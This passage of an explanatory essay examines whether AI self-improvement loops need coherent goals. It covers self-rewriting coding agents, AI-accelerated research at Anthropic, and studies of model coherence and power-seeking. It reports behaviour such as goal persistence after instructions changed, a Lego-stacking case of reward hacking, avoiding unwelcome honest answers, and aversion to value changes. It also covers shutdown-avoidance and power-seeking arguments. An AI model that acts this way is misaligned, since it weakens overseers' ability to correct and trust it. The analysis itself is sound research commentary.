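| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SelfSearch with GPT, SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
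| SelfSearch with DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

In every comparison, the loop did better when the improver changed, although SelfSearch's results differed by only a few tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original improver still achieved about 60% of the full gain, so most of the progress did not depend on the improver getting better. The evolved improvers also broke fewer agents. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents they produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes.

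These results are reasonably good evidence that an agent can become better at improving agents, but not that it keeps getting better. All three systems began with a deliberately simple improver, and replacing crude editing tools with normal ones could explain much of the difference. None of the studies measured whether the work needed for each improvement kept falling, which is Sunehag's test for recursive improvement.

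Such a test would be simple in principle. Researchers could save the improver after, say, 0, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, give each version the same starting agent and budget, and compare how much it achieves. Hyperagents made this comparison for an original and an evolved improver and found a large difference. The ignition test for AIDE² used a much stronger reference, the engineers' own agent, and found none. These results would fit an early gain that levels off, but the two studies differ too much for this to prove much. The test would also be expensive, because every point in the comparison requires several full runs of the loop.

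### Whether any loop ran without a criterion

SelfSearch had no score, but its agents had plenty of guidance about what counted as better. All of them had instructions to make changes that increased useful capability or reliability and worked across many kinds of task, along with a warning about features that would add to running costs. The GPT agents' overall goal was to get better at improving agents, including themselves, while the DeepSeek agents' goal was to get better at solving tasks. The researchers had refined these texts over trial searches by reading what the agents did, so people had done some selecting before the search began.

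The agents also ran local checks on their edits, and the surrounding software confirmed that each successor met the basic requirements for running. Most importantly, the models had already been trained to program well, and a model with that training can usually tell a useful tool from a useless one without a benchmark. SelfSearch therefore has a criterion, which lies in the instructions and the model's own judgement.

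A control experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to having no goal. The researchers removed the archive, so the loop always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code, regardless of its score, though the diagnostic procedure still had access to test results. Performance rose only from 20.0% to 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot. Hyperagents made no significant progress on paper review or robot rewards under a similar rule.

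SelfSearch also keeps every successor, but it still improved. The most likely reason is that it used models from 2026, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made its changes with one from 2024. Better models make fewer harmful changes, so removing those changes afterwards matters less. The instructions and the records also differed, and nobody has run the two loops with the same model to see how much each difference matters.

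If this explanation is right, the better an agent's own standards are, the less its loop needs an outside test. SelfSearch would then be more like Omohundro's self-improver, which examines itself for weaknesses, than like a population under selection. But the agent's standards still fall well short of a coherent goal. The instructions list capability, reliability, generality and economy as aims without specifying how to trade them off, and the two lineages worked towards different aims while borrowing each other's tools. The model may still weigh these qualities consistently, but ten generations of useful changes don't show that it does.

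## How AI companies improve their models

The coding agents in the last section rewrote their harnesses but did not change the models inside them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI improve the model itself, which takes code, data, many people and huge numbers of chips. Their current models do a growing share of the work on the next ones.

The engineer Eric Drexler predicted a loop of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research consists of tasks, such as preparing data and running tests, that AI systems can take over one at a time. Suppose one AI service writes practice problems for a new model, a second speeds up the training code and a third grades the result. Each finishes its task and stops. The new model is better than the models behind these services and can replace any of them in the next round, although no service modified itself or had an aim beyond its own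 task.

Drexler concluded that recursive improvement doesn't need a self-modifying agent. He also argued that a system of services need not maximize a utility function even if each service does, much as a committee of three managers can lack a consistent ranking even if each manager has one. In 2023, he thought language models had so far developed as he had described, since companies were already using models to generate training data for other models. But he conceded that general-purpose agents now looked easier to build than he had expected.

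### One system or a whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few insights into how minds work might let a system improve itself faster than outsiders could follow. Hanson expected improvement to stay spread across the economy, because he thought capability comes mostly from a large stock of separate tools and knowledge that many firms produce and trade.

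Hanson compared a self-improving AI to a city. A growing city attracts skilled people, who make it a better place to do business, so it grows further. Yet no city has outgrown all the others, because cities depend on goods and ideas from elsewhere, their own ideas spread to other cities, and crowding raises their costs.

The comparison with a city is weak in one respect, because software is far easier to copy. Another city would need decades to reproduce a good port or university, but a company can quickly put a better model on all its machines. If a change makes 10,000 copies of a research agent 5% more productive, the company gains the equivalent of 500 more agents.

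Easy copying also helps rivals, so a company gets ahead only if it can keep its improvements to itself, as Anthropic tries to do. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study its progress, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Both sides of the debate can use this as evidence, because the information would help others if it spread, as Hanson would expect, but for now Anthropic is stopping it from spreading.

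### The work that models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

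Anthropic regularly tests its models on a small version of a research loop. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

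Claude agents have also worked on the more open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

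OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced on September 6 that it had done so, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek cautions that OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

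### Who decides what to keep

People set the goals at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, they decide what needs to be done, and several agents then work on limited parts of it. Anthropic's engineers give Claude a goal and mostly let it choose the method. Models therefore propose most of the changes, at least to code.

People and machines both help decide which changes to keep. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier website failures. Engineers also review code, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so they have become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more project ideas than the company can pursue, so somebody still has to choose among them.

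This arrangement supports Drexler's claim about self-modification. When a version of Claude improves the training code, that version doesn't change, and a later model benefits. But Drexler emphasized a variety of specialized tools, whereas Anthropic uses one general-purpose family of models to write code, run experiments and review work. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of error when writing code, it may also overlook it when reviewing. Independent services would be less likely to share that weakness.

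### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

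The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A program or a model can grade most of the tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

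Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate of progress. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in the amount of computation used for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If these effects simply add up, AI assistance raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 1.9 times. Most of the evidence for the 80% figure is secret, so outsiders can't check it.

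Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's but less public. In an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

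METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. People were therefore still in charge of those parts when progress roughly doubled. If METR is right about the cause, an AI system can greatly speed up its successors' development without a plan to improve itself. However, the people directing it did have such a plan.

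### How much faster the researchers must be

To double the pace of progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at two to three times.

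Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*C*) are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* doesn't change, discovering algorithms three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

Finally, researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so the amount of labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report a figure of about twelve. But Cotra's estimate depends on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, and if METR's is too high, Cotra's is too.

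Kwa (2026), also of METR, based an estimate on the amount of code instead. If the additional code was as good as the old code, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. The result is a minimum for an earlier period, so it is compatible with Cotra's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

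AI can make researchers ten times as productive only if the steps it doesn't speed up took at most a tenth of their original time. If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, a job that took 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as productive. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the gain could not exceed five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, which would be just low enough for a tenfold gain, but its problems with code review suggest that other steps are slow as well.

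None of this establishes recursive improvement in Sunehag's sense, because in Cotra's model each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only because AI supplies so much extra labour.

### The returns threshold

If AI eventually did all of the research, whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly good ideas became harder to find. Growth models commonly represent this with the equation

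growth rate of *S* = *a* × *E*^*λ* / *S*^*β*.

*S* is the quality of the software, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it. *E* is research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people or agents working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder each improvement becomes as the software gets better.

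When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling *S* doubles the amount of research those chips can do, so *E* grows in proportion to *S*. With suitable units, the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *S*^(*λ* − *β*).

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research effort. If it is above 1, better software raises the growth rate, so the software improves by a larger percentage each year. At exactly 1 the percentage stays the same, and below 1 it falls.

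Suppose that doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, so *λ* is about 0.58, and that the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. If each doubling makes further progress 20% slower for the same effort, the combined effect is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Each doubling is then 1.2 times as fast as the last, so the second takes 10 months. If each doubling instead makes further progress 50% slower, the combined effect is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each doubling then takes a third longer than the last, so the second takes 16 months.

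| Doubling of software quality | Returns of about 1.8 | Returns of about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 16 months |
| Third | 8.3 months | 21.3 months |
| Fourth | 6.9 months | 28.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.8 months | 37.9 months |
| Total | 43 months | 116 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 72 months. That can't happen, so the equation must eventually stop applying, perhaps because no better algorithms remain. In the second case, the loop never stops, but its progress slows according to a power law, as the fitness gains of Lenski's bacteria did.

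The need for experiments makes the threshold harder to reach. If the supply of chips for experiments is fixed and Cotra's square-root rule holds, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The loop then accelerates only if each doubling of software quality slows further progress by less than 29%.

METR's findings don't settle which side of the threshold AI research is on. The number of chips and employees at Anthropic changed during the year, and people still did part of the work, so the simplified equation doesn't apply. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that returns stay high, which one year of faster progress can't show.

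No term in the equation represents a goal, so the same curve could describe one agent with a utility function, thousands of AI services or a group of competing companies. Goals may still affect the numbers. A well-coordinated group would duplicate less work, which would raise *λ*, and *E* includes only the effort that goes into improving software. If a company moved half of its research agents to customer service, *E* would halve. The equation therefore gives no reason to think that acceleration requires a coherent goal, but it assumes that something keeps directing effort towards improvement.

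### A company's aims and an industry's

Inside one company, senior managers provide much of this direction. They decide how to divide the chips among teams, which model to train next and when to release it. They also have measures, such as Anthropic's capability index, that summarize progress in a single number. A company is therefore considerably more unified than American retailing, but it still falls short of having a coherent goal. It also wants safety, revenue and a good reputation, and its managers can't tell from a capability index how much of one to give up for another.

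The AI industry can move in a direction that none of its members would choose. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow the improvement of AI. METR found that during the same period the company was moving about twice as fast as before. His call and the company's speedup may be consistent, rather than a sign that its departments want different things. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but worries that slowing down alone would let less cautious companies catch up.

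Suppose two companies each rank three outcomes from best to worst: both slow down, both continue, only the other continues. If neither can check what the other is doing, each may continue for fear that only the other will. The industry's speed would then be neither company's first choice, even though both have consistent preferences. Hanson's picture therefore fits the industry better than it fits any one company. It is hard to say how long that will last, because a company whose improvements compounded in secret could become most of the industry.

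### What changes as people leave the loop

People are handing the process over to AI models roughly in order, starting with most of the coding and some of the design of experiments, but they still choose the problems. Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%.

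In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can therefore often correct a researcher's mistake, but they are not yet a good substitute for a researcher who is choosing well. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

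Drexler argued that people could leave the core of the research loop and still guide it from outside, for instance by monitoring the results and deciding how to use them. People would then still set the criterion while models did everything else. This works only while people can judge what the models produce, and Anthropic's reviewers are already struggling to keep up with the code. The company fears that rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. If reviewers rely on other models to find such faults, those models partly determine the criterion, even though people still formally approve each change.

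The loop might then become more coherent, although nobody had given it a goal. The three managers' votes went in a circle because each manager ranked the projects differently. Three copies of one manager would vote the same way, so their committee would have that manager's consistent ranking. If a company replaced hundreds of researchers with thousands of copies of one model, it could lose much of the disagreement that now keeps its aims from being unified. But the loop would become more coherent only if the model itself ranked outcomes consistently. A model whose preferences changed with the wording of a question, or from one task to the next, would bring those inconsistencies into every part of the loop.

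## Measurements of coherence in AI models

A self-improvement loop that starts without a coherent goal could end with one if AI models become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for this trend by asking 23 language models of different sizes to choose between outcomes.

### Choices between outcomes

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since order can affect the answer.

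They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Because the answers varied, the function gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

*P*(1 over 2) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in utility into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, all with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time.

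Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also found some support for Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its goal. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended more strongly to dislike big reversals. They caution that this doesn't mean current models actively resist changes to their values.

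The test can't distinguish incomplete preferences, like those of Wentworth's committee, from indifference, because a model has to answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. Slightly improving one option would help to tell them apart, because it should settle the choice for an indifferent model but might not for one with incomplete preferences.

### Different wording, different preferences

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices about saving lives in different countries that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran the experiment got a figure of about six, which fell below two when each option also stated that the people in the other option would die. The lead researcher replied that the two wordings describe different situations, but agreed that the models have no single utility function.

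Wording can change a model's choice even when the situation is the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second. A utility function over outcomes can't explain this difference, because the outcomes were the same in both versions.

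*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models estimate how much a person would pay for things. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a chair, but also that they would pay $15 to swap the chair for the lamp. An agent that acted on these estimates could buy the chair and then pay for the swap, spending $35 on a lamp worth $30. The judgments concern somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own. But an AI agent that shops for its owner would still lose money this way.

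A model can therefore be highly consistent within one type of question but inconsistent across types. This limits what the trend in *Utility Engineering* implies for a self-improvement loop, in which a model writes code, reviews changes and picks experiments under many different instructions.

### Whether preferences affect the work

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended but still hypothetical questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

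Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

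Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because a direct appeal to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Plainly harmful outcomes did affect their work. Entries written when winning would fund such an outcome beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

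Other experiments do find preferences in models' behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models have strong and stable preferences about how they spend their time, including a tendency to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that would lead to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. So preferences may influence which tasks a model takes on and when it gives up, without affecting how well it writes an essay.

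### Random and systematic errors

A model with a consistent but wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it measures the share of the error that is random.

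Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. A small model answers 104 half the time and 112 the other half, while a large model answers 98 or 104.

| Model | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 108 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Large | 101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The large model has less of both kinds of error, but a much higher random share.

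In tests on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the random share of errors rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher random share, though they were about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for most of them. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of random errors.

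*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could cause answers to vary more in longer attempts. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could justify several, so this would happen with any model.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors was random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance. The team interprets this as models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

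They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a very capable model could have a high random share because it makes few errors of any kind, as in the table, and that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The critics are right that this measure is weak evidence of whether a model has a goal, since it leaves out everything the model does correctly.

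The split is still useful for understanding self-improvement loops, because an outside test can filter out random errors much more easily than systematic ones. If each of a model's proposed changes has a one-in-three chance of being harmful, three independent attempts will all be harmful only one time in 27, and a good test can otherwise pick one that isn't. More attempts won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. A loop can therefore make steady progress with a model whose errors are mostly random.

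### Effort towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly off. To estimate what the model could achieve with full effort, the researchers asked it to find the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that accurately. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers 16.8 cm, the model gained 1.8 cm over random out of a possible 2.4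 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements of the blocks when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. The score was not closely related to ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the plan.

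Most of these models date from 2024, and all are now well behind the best ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer but small model, GPT-OSS-20B, in simple mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the exit every time. But the key had also become attractive in itself. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

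### Keeping to a goal under pressure

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stick to a goal over time. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to reduce emissions. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share of that budget in stocks that go against its instructions.

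In the *Technical Report* (2025) that introduced this simulation, all the agents tended to drift more under such pressure. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, some continued in the same direction, and others recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment.

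When agents in a self-improvement loop learn from their predecessors' records, as they do in SelfSearch, a change of aim could pass from one version to the next through those records. This could happen even if nobody selected for the change and the underlying model stayed the same.

An agent can also persist with a goal after it has been told to change it. When Menon and colleagues switched an agent's instructions from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The models were continuing an earlier pattern of behaviour rather than protecting a goal they valued.

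### Why the results differ

Stated preferences, consistency of action and persistence in pursuing a goal are different quantities, so one agent can score well on some and badly on others. Suppose a trading agent always says in surveys that it prefers low emissions to high profits. When its owner tells it to maximize profit, it does so for 30 rounds despite pressure to stop. Its occasional mistakes differ each time it sees the same market data. Mazeika's method would show consistent preferences, Menon's would show strong persistence, and Hägele's would show mostly random errors.

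Coherence arguments depend on whether a system's choices fit a single ranking across all its activities when those choices use up resources it values. None of these tests fully measures this. *Utility Engineering* comes closest because it tests directly for circular preferences, but answering its questions uses up nothing the model values. The tower and trading tests involve extended action, but the prompt supplies the goals. An agent that adopts whatever goal it receives can do well on each task without ranking outcomes consistently across tasks. Random variation alone is the weakest evidence of incoherence, since an agent can choose at random between equally good options without losing anything by its own standards.

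The trend with scale could come from developers, one of Grace's three routes to coherence, rather than from models finding and repairing their own conflicts. Developers train models to be reliable, and may put more effort into their larger ones. *Utility Engineering* compares finished models with one another, so it can't separate these explanations.

None of the studies followed one system through repeated self-modification. Menon's handovers come closest, but the successor was a separate model that people had trained, and it inherited only a record of past actions. The experiments on self-rewriting coding agents followed a sequence of versions but measured success on tasks, and mostly left the model inside the agent unchanged. It is therefore still unknown whether a system's preferences become more consistent as it rewrites itself.

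## What the evidence means for arguments about AI risk

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on what such systems would try to achieve. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the problem of power-seeking. In outline:

1. People will build AI systems that far surpass them at most tasks.
2. These systems will be goal-directed.
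3. Power helps to achieve most goals, so systems with many different goals will seek it.
4. Some of these systems will gain enough power to take control of the future away from humanity.

The third premise relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many different final goals. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or rent more computers. On the fourth premise, Bales and colleagues describe three ways systems could gain power. The systems could outthink people, they could become so numerous that together they hold great power, or people could hand over power because the systems do useful work.

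### Where self-improvement comes in

Self-improvement can support the first premise, because a loop might quickly turn systems that match people into systems that far surpass them. The loop doesn't need a coherent goal to do this, and the growth equation for AI research has no term for one. Self-improvement can also support the second premise through Omohundro's argument that a system that can rewrite itself will remove its inconsistencies and end up with a single goal.

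The evidence from firms, bacteria and coding agents weakens only the support for the second premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system has a coherent goal, then learns that it has been improving itself for years. If self-improvement were impossible without a coherent goal, the chance would rise to 100%. If it were twice as likely with a coherent goal as without one, the chance would rise to 67%, and if it were equally likely either way, the chance would stay at 50%. The evidence makes the first case very hard to defend but doesn't show which of the other two is correct.

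The premise also has support that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Grace lists two possible reasons to expect goal-directed systems: they are economically valuable, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. A person can give a goal-directed system an objective and leave the planning to it, whereas a system without goals needs someone to work out each task.

Grace doubts that customers would want a system that pursues one goal in everything it does. A heating controller that also opens the windows is useful, but one that did everything possible to keep a room at 68 degrees might build a mining empire to pay for upgrades to the house. If such systems cause trouble whenever their owners make a small mistake in describing the goal, there is a market for systems that make an outcome more likely without searching for every way to achieve it. Grace calls these "weak pseudo-agents".

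In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that the argument for AI risk doesn't need utility functions. They count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. They agree that a system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease, has to find new methods, and they expect most of these to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder to achieve. Once one political party uses a powerful AI system to place its election advertisements, the other party needs one that can beat it.

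Nothing that loops without a coherent goal have done so far contradicts this version of the second premise. A loop that keeps whatever works could produce a system that reliably achieves difficult objectives but ranks outcomes inconsistently elsewhere. The weak point is the claim that most new methods would be harmful, which Jenner and Treutlein support with examples of unintended side effects in present systems. Working within a fixed budget, AIDE² found a better research agent than its engineers had built in two years. Improving a research agent is a much easier objective than preventing all disease, so this result shows only that new methods needn't involve seizing resources.

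### How much power an agent would want

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. But an agent might not pursue everything that would be useful to it, and one that does pursue power might stop far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too.

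A perfectly coherent agent could refuse to rob the bank for the same reason, since a utility function can give weight to other people. Coherence alone therefore doesn't make an agent dangerous. The argument also requires some reason to think the agent would place little value on humans staying in control.

One common reason to expect misaligned AI is that developers may train systems on a poor substitute for what they want. In an experiment that Thorstad cites, engineers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system learned to turn the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. Thorstad replies that misalignment needn't be catastrophic, since even a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned. Modern language models also understand instructions far better than such simple systems. When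 Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weak evidence of how it would act. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, stated preferences mostly did not affect how well the models performed. Thorstad's point about understanding therefore rules out some crude mistakes, but it doesn't show that a capable system would give the right weight to what it understands.

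A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) provides a more formal defence of the third premise. Suppose an agent must either shut down or enter a room with nine places, any of which it can stay in forever. It cares only about where it ends up, and the ten possible endings all have different values. If we shuffle these values among the endings in every possible way, shutdown is best in one tenth of the cases, and the agent avoids it in the rest. The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated choices and shows that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal under most such shuffles.

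Thorstad objects that adding harmless options could defeat the argument. Thorstad's example replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a region that the agent can never leave and that offers 90 places to count sheep. By the same method, entering Dreamland is best in 90 cases out of 99, or about 91%. Either developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that the 90 places are all much the same. Thorstad has more sympathy with the second answer. If it is right, the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

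The theorem also doesn't describe how a system acquires its values. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a road crossing than to help her, but a person who wants to help her doesn't want that just by luck. Training might similarly make some values far more likely than others.

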